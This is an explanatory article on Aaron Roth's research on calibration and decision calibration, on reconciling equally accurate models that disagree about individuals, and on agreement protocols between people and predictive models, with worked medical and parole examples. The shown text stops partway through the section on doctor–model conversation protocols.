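# Aaron Roth on Predictions for Decision Makers and Agreement Between Models and People

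## Which predictions can a decision maker safely act on?

Aaron Roth is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he holds the Henry Salvatori chair in computer and cognitive science. He and Michael Kearns wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), a book for general readers about building privacy and fairness into algorithms, and much of his earlier research is on those two subjects. In recent years he has increasingly written about what makes a forecast safe to act on and how parties with different information can come to agree, nearly always with coauthors. In fall 2026 he is teaching a course called The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment.

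In this work, a prediction is a number or list of numbers that estimates something not yet known, such as a 40% chance that a patient has a disease. A downstream decision maker is a person or system that uses the prediction to choose an action. The decision maker has a utility function $u(a, y)$, which gives the value of taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The best response to a prediction is the action with the highest expected utility if the prediction is correct.

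The usual measure of accuracy is squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. It doesn't depend on how people use the prediction, so a model can have a low squared error and still lead someone to make bad choices. Calibration is closer to what a decision maker needs. A forecast is calibrated if the outcome occurs in a share $p$ of the cases given a prediction of $p$. For example, if a rain forecast is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

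Swap regret measures how much a decision maker lost by following the predictions. For each action she took, some single action would have given the best average result across those same cases, possibly the one she took. Her swap regret is the average gain, over all cases, from switching to those best actions. For example, a doctor has swap regret if she would have done better by treating every patient she sent home. Gains she could have made only by picking out a few of those patients with hindsight don't count, because a replacement has to apply every time she took the action.

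Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that a decision maker who best responds to calibrated forecasts has no swap regret. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome occurred in 40% of the cases with a forecast of 0.4, so the action that looked best at 0.4 was the best one on average in those cases. The same is true of every other forecast value, so no other rule for turning these forecasts into actions would have done better.

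A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A forecaster who gives every patient the overall disease rate is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify which patients are at higher risk.

### What full calibration costs

Full calibration requires a separate check at every value the prediction can take. A single probability rounded to the nearest tenth has only 11 possible values, so the check is easy. A prediction over seven skin conditions, with probabilities in tenths that sum to one, has 8,008 possible values. A prediction over the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, has more than $10^{23}$, and no dataset will hold enough cases of each.

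*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), by Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues including Roth, describes the resources needed for full calibration as exponential in the number of quantities to predict. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) gives a method that, for a fixed tolerated error, needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. But that number still grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable, so full calibration to a fine tolerance over many outcomes remains impractical.

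### Decision calibration

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know only which side of a threshold each prediction falls on, so she has no use for 8,008 distinctions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to define a weaker requirement called decision calibration. When predictions meet it, a decision maker can use them to correctly compute the average loss of her decision rule before seeing any outcomes. Noarov and colleagues strengthened this slightly, so that she can also correctly estimate what she would have got by switching actions. Their version requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome among the cases that lead to each action, which is one condition per action, however many predictions there are.

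This is enough to rule out swap regret when utility is linear in the outcome. Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds. It covers any table of payoffs over a finite list of outcomes, so long as the decision maker cares about her expected payoff. The proof takes the cases in which the forecast led to action $a$ and compares $a$ with any alternative $b$:

1. In each of these cases $u(a, p) \ge u(b, p)$, since otherwise $a$ would not have been the best response.
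2. Average over the cases and write $\bar p$ for the average prediction. Because utility is linear, $u(a, \bar p) \ge u(b, \bar p)$.
3. Decision calibration makes $\bar p$ equal to the average outcome $\bar y$, so $u(a, \bar y) \ge u(b, \bar y)$.
4. By linearity again, $a$ really did pay at least as much as $b$ would have paid, on average over these cases.

Since $a$ and $b$ could be any pair of actions, no replacement helps. If the averages match only roughly, weighting each action's mismatch by how often that action comes up gives a bound. The swap regret is at most twice the sum of these weighted mismatches, multiplied by a constant that measures how steeply utility changes with the outcome.

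Suppose a model gives every patient in group A a 0.4 chance of disease and every patient in an equally large group B a 0.8 chance. The true rates are 0.5 and 0.7, so the model is not calibrated. Treating a patient is worth the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not) minus a threshold that represents the burden of treatment. Not treating is worth 0.

A doctor with a threshold of 0.3 treats everyone. The average prediction and the average outcome among her patients are both 0.6. She expects a utility of 0.3 per patient and gets it. She has no regret, even though the model's predictions are wrong for both groups.

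A doctor with a threshold of 0.45 treats group B but not group A. This is a mistake, because group A's true rate is 0.5 and treating it would have gained 0.05 per patient. Averaged over both groups, his swap regret is 0.025. Decision calibration fails for him because the patients he didn't treat had an average prediction of 0.4 but an average outcome of 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that repairs such a model. It finds the division of the predictions among the available actions that has the largest average errors, corrects each prediction by the average error of its part, and repeats. If run for the 0.45 doctor alone, it would raise group A to 0.5 and lower group B to 0.7. He would then treat everyone, and the algorithm would stop because the average prediction and the average outcome would both be 0.6. Squared error would fall from 0.24 to 0.23. With $K$ actions and a tolerance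 of $\epsilon$, the number of steps is at most proportional to $K/\epsilon^2$, and the amount of data needed is polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes. Squared error does not increase, apart from sampling error.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images in seven categories. A hospital that trusted the original network when deciding whom to treat would generally have had a much larger loss than the predictions implied. After recalibration, the two figures nearly matched. Over 500 randomly drawn loss functions with three actions, the gap shrank within about five steps, but the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit in this test was knowing the loss in advance. The method helped less on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, where it was also more prone to overfitting. They also warn that the model provider's guarantee to the hospital is about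 averages, and the hospital cannot pass it on to an individual patient.

### Serving every decision maker at once

If the forecaster knows both doctors, she can satisfy both. Noarov and colleagues study forecasts that arrive one round at a time, where an adversary may choose the outcomes. Their algorithm takes any list of conditions and keeps the predictions nearly right on average under each. It tracks the accumulated error on every condition, gives the most weight to the worst, and then picks a randomized prediction such that the weighted error will not grow much in expectation, whatever the outcome. Such a prediction exists because of a standard fact about two-player games. If the forecaster knew the adversary's distribution over outcomes she could simply predict its average, and the minimax theorem lets her do as well without knowing it. The error grows only with the logarithm of the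 number of conditions, so adding another thousand doctors costs little. (The adversary here controls the outcomes; a predictor with aims of its own is a different problem.)

The problem is that the forecaster needs to know the doctors' utilities. If she had known only about the 0.3 doctor, she could have published the original forecast in good faith, and the 0.45 doctor would have been harmed by acting on it.

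*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) removed that requirement. When utility is linear, the predictions that lead to a given action form a convex set, so if 0.5 and 0.7 both make treatment best, 0.6 does too. For a single probability, these convex sets are intervals. A forecast that is right on average over every interval is therefore right on average over the predictions that lead to each action, for any such decision maker. In the patient example, the interval from 0 to 0.45 contains only group A, and the average there is off by 0.1, so this forecaster would have to correct the error even without knowing about the doctor whose threshold is 0.45.

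On a grid of about $\sqrt T$ predictions, where $T$ is the number of rounds, there are only about $T$ intervals. Every decision maker's average swap regret then falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the number of actions. For full calibration, by contrast, Qiao and Valiant had proved that no forecaster can reduce the average calibration error that fast, even when predicting a single probability.

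Keeping error small on intervals is easier than keeping calibration error small because the errors add up differently. Calibration error sums the absolute error at every distinct prediction. A decision maker with three actions has only three intervals to consider, and errors within an interval can cancel. This difference matters only when some error remains, since a single point is also an interval, and a forecast with no error on any interval would be fully calibrated.

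With two quantities to predict, the convex sets are polygons, which are far more numerous, and regret falls more slowly, as $T^{-3/8}$. Beyond two dimensions, a naive count of the convex sets is doubly exponential and the approach no longer works. Roth and Shi instead list possible utility functions on a fine grid, which requires a known cap on the number of actions. This method also has trouble because best responses can change abruptly between nearly identical utility functions. Suppose the forecast alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, and the outcome is 1 after every 0.49 and 0 after every 0.51. Someone who acts at 0.49 or above acts every time, and for her the forecast is right on average. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong every time, even though the two people's utilities differ by less than 0.02.

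So in higher dimensions Roth and Shi assume a smoothed best response, in which the decision maker picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta \cdot \text{utility})$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly she favors the better action. When the forecast is 0.4, the doctor whose threshold is 0.45 thinks treatment is worse by 0.05. With $\eta = 20$ he still treats 27% of the time, and with $\eta = 200$ he practically never does. Economists have long used this model of slightly noisy choice, and in the theorem $\eta$ is high enough over a long run that the behavior is close to exact best response.

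Under this assumption, swap regret falls as $T^{-1/3}$ in any number of dimensions, and the dimension adds only a polynomial factor. The best rate then known through calibration was $T^{-1/(2d+1)}$ for $d$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the regret takes about two million times as many rounds at that rate, but eight times as many with Roth and Shi's method. The running time of their method still grows exponentially with the dimension, and they call finding an efficient version the most compelling open problem from the work. Until someone finds one, the high-dimensional result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

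### Measuring the harm from miscalibration

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines Calibration Decision Loss as the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from replacing each prediction with the true frequency of the event when that prediction is made. The older standard, expected calibration error, is the average absolute gap between the predictions and those frequencies. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a 0.4 forecast and on 80% of the days with a 0.6 forecast. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but a person who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 0.5 or above loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what she does.

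Someone else may still lose, so Calibration Decision Loss takes the worst case over all decision makers. In general, it is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the expected calibration error. For the two patient groups, the expected calibration error is 0.1 and Calibration Decision Loss is between 0.05 and 0.10. Hu and Wu also gave a forecasting method for yes-or-no outcomes whose Calibration Decision Loss falls at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt T$. Unlike Roth and Shi's bound, this rate has no factor for the number of actions.

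Checking a finished model is harder than training a forecaster to do well. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a measure should be testable, meaning that people can estimate it from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use a simple example to show why Calibration Decision Loss is not testable. In their example, a perfectly calibrated model makes predictions spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two cases in a sample share exactly the same prediction, so with hindsight one could map each prediction to the outcome that followed it. The loss computed on the sample is then at least 1/9, however large the sample, though the true value is zero.

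Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which checks averages over intervals, much as Roth and Shi do. People can estimate it well, but it bounds regret only against changes that keep the predictions in order, unless one accepts a bound that worsens with the number of actions. Bairaktari and colleagues allow every kind of swap by changing what the decision maker does. She randomly rounds the prediction up or down to a coarse grid, keeping its expected value the same, and best responds to the rounded number. Their measure sets the coarseness of the grid to balance rounding error against the loss it detects. If the measure is at most $\alpha$, her swap regret is at most $4\alpha$.

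The new measure's estimation error shrinks nearly as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, while that of an older measure based on binning shrinks only as one over the cube root. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes ten thousand cases with the new measure and a million with the older one. In their experiments, cutoff calibration error stopped tracking swap regret when the best correction reversed the order of some predictions, but the new measure kept tracking it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it also meets both demands.

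### Taking a partly calibrated forecast at face value

A decision maker often has to use a model with whatever guarantees it already has. A hospital, for example, might know only that a model's predictions are right on average over all patients. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (ICLR 2026), Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, including Roth, (2025) study how a cautious decision maker should act in this situation. She chooses the rule for turning predictions into actions that has the best worst-case result across all possibilities consistent with the model's guarantees.

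If the decision maker can rely only on the overall average, then in the worst case the individual predictions carry no information, so she should ignore them and respond to the average. In the patient example that average is 0.6, so the 0.45 doctor who follows this cautious rule treats everyone and gains 0.15 per patient, compared with 0.125 when he took the predictions at face value. But if the predictions of 0.4 and 0.8 had been exactly right, he would have gained more, 0.175, by taking them at face value. If the guarantee holds separately within bins of predictions, as it does after common recalibration methods, the cautious rule is to respond to the average of each bin.

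Kiyani and colleagues prove that once a forecast's guarantees include decision calibration, even a cautious decision maker should take the forecast at face value and choose the action that would be best if it were correct. This rule is called best response, and adding further guarantees does not change the result. No rule can guarantee more than best response earns when every prediction is exactly right, because the guarantees always leave that case possible. Under decision calibration, the average prediction matches the average outcome for each action, so best response earns that same amount in every possible case. A single forecast can meet the conditions of many decision makers at once, and each of them can then take it at face value.

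This is a statement about what she can know, and another policy may still do better than best response in the actual world. Suppose the true rates in groups A and B were 0.2 and 1.0. The average is still 0.6, so the model remains decision calibrated for the 0.3 doctor, who treats everyone. She would do better not to treat group A. But she can't use the guarantee to tell this case from the one in which the predictions are exact, where not treating group A would make her worse off.

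For models without decision calibration, Kiyani and colleagues use a guarantee that ordinary training already provides. When a network with a linear final layer reaches a stationary point of squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. They trained such networks on bike-rental counts and California house values, gave the decision maker three actions in each case, and compared the cautious rule with best response. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule did slightly worse, with average utility of 0.463 against 0.474 for bikes and 0.207 against 0.216 for houses. When they altered the outcomes to hurt best response as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious rule did better, with 0.412 against 0.393 for bikes and 0.166 against 0.155 for houses. Because the researchers built those shifts to be the worst possible, the test confirms the theory and measures the size of the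 trade-off, but it does not measure how often such shifts happen in practice.

The theorem about taking forecasts at face value assumes that the calibration conditions hold exactly and that the decision maker cares about expected utility. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proved that a set of likely outcomes is the right prediction to give a decision maker who instead wants to avoid bad results with high probability. She should then choose the action whose worst result across the outcomes in that set is best.

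## What should be done when two equally accurate models disagree about a person?

Suppose a parole board releases a prisoner only if the chance that police will arrest him for a violent crime within 18 months is below 40%. The board knows whether each prisoner has an earlier violent conviction and whether he is under 25, and the four combinations are equally common. In the past, police arrested 80% of the parolees with both risk factors, 50% of those with exactly one and 20% of those with neither.

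One model uses only convictions, and gives 0.65 to everyone with a violent conviction and 0.35 to everyone else. A second uses only age, and gives 0.65 to everyone under 25 and 0.35 to everyone else. Bob is 40 and has a violent conviction, so the board would keep him in prison if it used the first model and release him if it used the second.

We can't choose between the models by accuracy, because both have a squared error of 0.2275. Both are also perfectly calibrated, yet they give different predictions for half of all prisoners. Researchers call it model multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate but give many individuals different predictions. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001.

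### Why nobody can measure Bob's probability

The board wants an individual probability, which is the probability of an outcome that can happen only once. Police will either arrest Bob or not, and nobody can release him a thousand times to count the arrests. People can only measure the average outcome for a group that includes him. Philosophers call such a group a reference class.

Bob belongs to many reference classes. The arrest rate is 65% among parolees with a violent conviction, 35% among those aged 25 or over, and 50% among those who are both. Even the last figure, which looks like the best one, could change if the board also considered his job, his family or his conduct in prison. If the board uses everything it knows about him, Bob is the only person left in the class, and his outcome is still unknown. This is the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949.

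The board has two predictions for Bob and can act on only one, even if the reference class problem is not actually a problem, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues. That paper treats probabilities as predictions that depend on a particular description of the case.

In machine learning, a model first assigns a number to each individual, and people then test the model on groups. If its average prediction for a large group is far from the average outcome there, the model must be wrong. Multicalibration, a method Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds models that pass this test on a long list of groups at once. But two models can both pass this test and still disagree about many people.

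Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, separate the traditional reference class problem, which concerns one person, from the problem of two well-supported models that disagree about many people. The traditional problem has no general solution, but the second problem does, because the people the models disagree about form a large group whose average outcome can be measured.

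### The Reconcile algorithm

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reconcile. The user chooses how large a difference counts as a disagreement, $\epsilon$, and what share of cases may stay in dispute, $\alpha$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find all cases in which the two predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$. If they make up less than a share $\alpha$ of all cases, stop.
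2. Split them into the cases where the first model is higher and the cases where the second is higher.
3. In each part, measure the average outcome and compare it with each model's average prediction.
4. Pick the model and the part for which the share of cases times the squared gap is largest. Shift all of that model's predictions in that part by the gap, so that they become right on average.
5. Go back to the first step.

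Without the split, the disagreements could cancel out. If the first model's predictions were higher for half the disputed cases and lower for the other half, both models could have the same average prediction, and the data might not show that either is wrong. Within each part of the split, the same model always predicts higher, so the two averages differ and can't both be right.

Suppose the models give 0.7 and 0.4 for the same 20% of patients, and 45% of those patients turn out to be ill. The first model is off by 0.25 and the second by 0.05, so the algorithm lowers the first model's predictions to 0.45. This cuts its squared error by $0.2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.0125$. The models now differ by 0.05 on these patients, which counts as agreement if $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

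In general, correcting an average error of $b$ on a share $m$ of cases cuts average squared error by $m \times b^2$. Adding $b$ to each prediction $f$ in the group changes the squared error of a case from $(y-f)^2$ to $(y-f)^2 - 2b(y-f) + b^2$. Since $y-f$ averages $b$ in the group, the average change there is $-2b^2 + b^2 = -b^2$. The rule holds however much the patients in the group differ from one another.

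It also explains why the process ends quickly. While the models disagree on at least a share $\alpha$ of cases, the larger part holds at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases. The two average predictions there are more than $\epsilon$ apart, so the true average is at least $\epsilon/2$ away from one of them. Correcting that model cuts its squared error by at least $(\alpha/2)(\epsilon/2)^2 = \alpha\epsilon^2/8$. The full algorithm rounds its corrections to a grid, which can cost up to half of this gain. Squared error can't fall below zero, so if the models start with errors $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of rounds is at most

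$$\frac{16\,(B_1 + B_2)}{\alpha\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and an error of 0.2 for each model, the bound is 3,200 rounds. This is very pessimistic because it is based on a gain of only 0.000125 per round, and the correction in the patient example gained a hundred times as much.

The algorithm needs fresh data that neither model was trained on. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, $\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$ cases are enough, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. Measuring the average outcome in one group of size $\alpha$ to within $\epsilon$ takes about $\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ cases. Getting the models to agree on nearly everyone therefore takes about $1/\alpha^2$ times as many, or 400 times as many when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The number of cases needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the models or the number of facts recorded about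 each person.

Collecting new data each time someone proposes a third or fourth model would be expensive, so Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable model", which comes with one reserved dataset. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group. If the group is large and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model is corrected. Otherwise it stays as it is. Carefully added noise limits how much the responses to challenges reveal about the reserved data, so the number of challenges the dataset can support grows exponentially with its size. Bob would have to find a large group that the model gets wrong, because his own case would not be enough for a challenge.

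### Why multiplicity arises

Researchers keep finding equally accurate models that disagree, even though such models can always be improved. Roth and colleagues explain that people usually search for the best model within a restricted class, such as linear models or decision trees of limited depth. Two models can tie for best in the class when every better model lies outside it.

The parole models are like this. Each is the best model that uses only one fact. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a small $\alpha$, Reconcile makes four corrections, after which both models predict 0.5 for everyone with exactly one risk factor, including Bob. Each model's squared error falls from 0.2275 to about 0.216. The corrected models use both facts, so neither belongs to the original class.

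Restricting the class is meant to prevent overfitting. Reconcile instead limits overfitting by making only a small number of corrections.

### Objections

Reconciled models can still be wrong. The two corrected parole models predict a rate of 0.65 for prisoners with both risk factors, though the true rate is 0.8. They agreed on 0.65 from the start, so the algorithm never checked it.

Roth and colleagues accept this and give an example in which no amount of outcome data could reveal the truth. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God chose half of all days at random in advance and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. If forecasters know only the date, the two worlds look the same. But if someone else forecast new days with a lower squared error, a person who had been predicting 50% every day would have to admit that those forecasts were better. Each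 correction lowers squared error and so moves toward the truth, but the corrections stop when the models agree, which may be well before they reach the truth.

Another objection is that the guarantee doesn't help the people whose predictions remain in dispute. Suppose the models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. The authors reply that few people are in his position, so an institution can handle their cases differently. It could send them to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favorable to the person. This reply depends on a representative sample. If the data contain too few people like Kasey, the population may contain many more of them than the guarantee implies.

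Both sides must also accept the same data, or at least the same way of collecting it, and be willing to change their models in response. If one side thinks arrest records are a poor measure of who commits violent crimes, measuring the arrest rate among the disputed prisoners won't persuade them.

One could also object that these models predict only averages over people who look the same in the records, not *individual* probabilities. The paper's answer is to add whatever is missing to the records, since the guarantees would be the same even if the records included the position of every molecule in Bob's body.

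### A test on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, gave Reconcile its first thorough test. (Tolbert also coauthored this paper.) They used five datasets common in fairness research, on subjects such as recidivism, credit and income. They trained pairs of models that differed in type, in the people they were trained on, or in the facts they used about the same people. They kept the pairs whose squared errors were within 0.05 of each other and whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. They reconciled each pair on a fifth of the data and tested the result on another fifth.

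In 4,517 runs, the algorithm always finished in one to seven rounds, while the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and the models generally became more accurate.

"Zero" here means that no predictions still differed by more than 0.2, which is a lenient standard. With that threshold, Reconcile could stop with one parole model giving Bob 0.5 and the other 0.35, and the board would still not know whether to release him.

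The researchers also combined larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another. This gave a squared error 0.032 lower than a majority vote and 0.012 lower than a model picked at random. But on a regression task, where they used averaging instead of voting, averaging had an error 0.130 lower than reconciliation. The error also depended on the order in which the models were reconciled. On one dataset, two orders gave errors of 0.146 and 0.155. A person's prediction can therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

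Reconciling did hold up better than majority voting when some of the models were bad. When the researchers replaced members of the set with random predictors, two or three were enough to spoil the majority vote, but the reconciled model stayed useful until all of them were random. In another test, they made one model's predictions random for a racial minority. After reconciliation, that model did almost as well for the group as the other model.

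Behzad and colleagues also prove that each reconciled model's error is at most the better model's error plus $4\epsilon + 3\alpha$. At their settings, $4\epsilon + 3\alpha$ is 0.95, which guarantees little because squared error can't exceed 1, so the evidence for robustness comes from the experiments. All five datasets are tabular, with no images or text.

### When the models agree but the decisions don't

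Close predictions can lead to different actions if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that Reconcile can even make decisions worse. In an example of their construction, half of all patients are certain to be healthy, half are certain to be ill, and a doctor treats anyone whose predicted chance of illness is above 0.5.

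| | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% |
| First model after Reconcile | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% |

The second model's predictions are higher for everyone, and their average of 0.5 matches the true rate. The first model's predictions average 0.3, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to each of them. The first model's squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the two models now agree on every patient. But a doctor who uses either one will treat all of the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

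Decision calibration isn't enough by itself either. It makes predictions right on average among the cases that lead to each action, but both of the original parole models have this property and still lead to different decisions for half of the prisoners. Du and colleagues prove the same point with their own example.

ReDCal repairs the models where they disagree about actions. In each round, it finds the largest group of people for whom the models recommend a particular pair of different actions and at least one model implies that the losses from those actions differ by more than a set margin. It corrects the model that is further off about that difference, then makes that model decision-calibrated within the group so that the correction doesn't lead to a worse action. The process ends after a limited number of rounds, when no such group is larger than a chosen size. Squared error falls,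 and the loss from decisions rises by no more than an amount the user can make as small as they like.

Two experiments compared ReDCal with Reconcile. The first used ImageNet, two standard image-recognition networks, and random loss functions over ten actions. The second used the HAM10000 skin images, two networks that were each about 88% accurate, and a choice between treating and not treating. On new images in both experiments, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions more than Reconcile did, but reduced squared error less. Reconcile sometimes increased the loss from decisions. Running ReDCal after ordinary decision calibration improved decisions further.

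ReDCal needs a list of the loss functions that matter, so it is better suited to a hospital that knows its own decisions than to a developer who serves unknown users.

### When separately trained models agree anyway

Reconciling two models takes extra data and some cooperation, so it would be convenient if they agreed without it. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which Roth coauthored, studies when this happens. The paper measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and relates this disagreement to the average of the two models, a third model that nobody needs to build.

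Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two models' errors on one case. The difference between their predictions is $r_1 - r_2$, and the error of their average is $(r_1 + r_2)/2$. Ordinary algebra gives

$$(r_1 - r_2)^2 = 2r_1^2 + 2r_2^2 - 4\left(\frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

Averaged over all cases, the disagreement equals twice the sum of the two models' squared errors, minus four times the squared error of the average of their predictions. If each model has a squared error of 0.20 and the average of their predictions has a squared error of 0.195, the disagreement is $2(0.20 + 0.20) - 4(0.195) = 0.02$.

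So two models can disagree a lot only if averaging them would improve accuracy a lot. This also shows that two equally accurate models that disagree can't both be the best available. Averaging is a cruder fix than Reconcile, though, because it doesn't use new data. For the patients with predictions of 0.7 and 0.4, averaging gives 0.55, but the observed rate was 0.45.

The identity is useful when the average belongs to a class of models only slightly larger than the original one. For example, averaging the outputs of two neural networks of size $n$ gives a network of size $2n$. If the best network of size $2n$ is hardly better than the best of size $n$, the average can't be much better than the two originals, so they must nearly agree. Eaton and colleagues apply this reasoning to four training methods. In the table, $R$ is the lowest squared error possible at a given size (for stacking, its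 expected value), and $s$ is how far training falls short of it.

| Training method | What it does | Disagreement is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | Trains $k$ models separately and combines them by linear regression | $4(R_k - R_{2k})$ in expectation |
| Gradient boosting | Adds $k$ simple models one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors | $32\tau^2/k$, plus a term for imperfect fitting |
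| Neural networks | Finds a nearly best network with $n$ internal nodes | $4(R_n - R_{2n} + s)$ |
| Regression trees | Finds a nearly best tree of depth $d$ | $4(R_d - R_{2d} + s)$ |

For gradient boosting, $\tau$ is the total weight that the best combination puts on the simple models. A variant of the method lets the user cap this weight, trading some accuracy for agreement. For stacking, provably no constant smaller than 4 works in general.

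The practical advice is to keep doubling the size of the model, measure the error on held-out data each time, and choose a size at which doubling hardly helps. If doubling would cut the error only from 0.200 to 0.195, the disagreement between two models with close to the lowest error possible at the smaller size will be about 0.02 or less. The size needed varies a lot. Error often falls as a power of model size, with exponents from 0.05 to 0.5 for large neural networks. Halving the bound on disagreement takes a network four times as large at an exponent of 0.5, but about a million times as large at 0.05.

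Agreement of this kind doesn't require accuracy. Two models that predict 0.5 for every coin flip agree perfectly, but their predictions don't help anyone guess the next flip. The authors suggest that their results may help explain why independently trained large language models agree more often than they would if their errors were random. Since models can agree without being accurate, such agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

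The bounds are also averages over people. A disagreement of 0.02 could mean that the two predictions differ by about 0.14 for everyone, or that they differ by 0.5 for 8% of people and not at all for the rest. In the second case, the models would still need reconciling for that 8%.

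## How can a person and an AI model reach agreement, and are they then right?

Reconcile works on two fixed models, which anyone with the right data can correct. Nobody can edit the beliefs of a doctor who disagrees with a model, and she may have noticed something that no record contains, such as how the patient reacted to touch. But she can look at the model's prediction, change her mind and answer, and the model can use her answer to make a new prediction.

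### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) studied two people who have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

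Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example equivalent to one of Aumann's shows. Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that a four-sided die shows 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the roll is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. The roll is 1, so Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Ben can't tell whether Ann knows his. As far as he knows, the roll could be 3, in which case Ann would think he might have seen a 4.

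Now Ben announces 1/3, and Ann answers 1/2. If the roll had been 3, she would have answered 0, so Ben can rule out a 3. He changes his answer to 1/2, and they agree, though neither has told the other what they saw.

The proof uses the set of all situations consistent with Ann and Ben's common knowledge. Ann's probability for the event is the same in each of these situations, so it equals the event's probability given the whole set. The same is true of Ben's. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so Ann's and Ben's probabilities are equal.

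Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people who repeatedly tell each other their probabilities will agree after finitely many steps, if the number of possible situations is finite. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) asked how many steps this takes. He proved that, however much each person knows, the two will come within $\epsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$ after on the order of $1/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ messages. He had expected some conversations to be absurdly long.

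Both theorems assume a shared prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning, in which each party updates on every message exactly as probability theory requires. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe the state of the world, the prior has to cover $2^{10{,}000}$ possibilities. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\epsilon^6\delta^3)$, which is eight billion when $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

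The assumption of a shared prior is also open to doubt. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, which might be evidence that their priors differ. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### A conversation between a doctor and a model

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, which Roth coauthored, obtain the same kind of bound without either assumption. Their agreement protocol covers a long series of cases, which they call days. With a doctor and a model, each day goes like this:

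1. A patient arrives. The model has the patient's records, and the doctor has her own observations.
2. The model predicts the chance of disease.
3. The doctor replies with her own prediction, which can take the model's into account.
4. If the two predictions are less than $\epsilon$ apart, the conversation ends. Otherwise the model makes a new prediction, the doctor replies again, and so on.
5. Once they agree, both learn whether the patient was ill.

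With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the model might start at 0.3 and the doctor might reply with 0.7. The model then moves to 0.5 and the doctor to 0.55, which is close enough to count as agreement.

In place of perfect reasoning, each party must satisfy conversation calibration. Its prediction in each round must be right on average given that prediction and the other party's last message. Among all patients for whom the model started at 0.3 and the doctor replied with 0.7, 70% must be ill. If $p_k$ is the prediction in round $k$ and $y$ is the outcome, then on the days that reach round $k$

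$$\text{average of } y \text{ given } p_k = v \text{ and } p_{k-1} = v' \text{ is } v.$$

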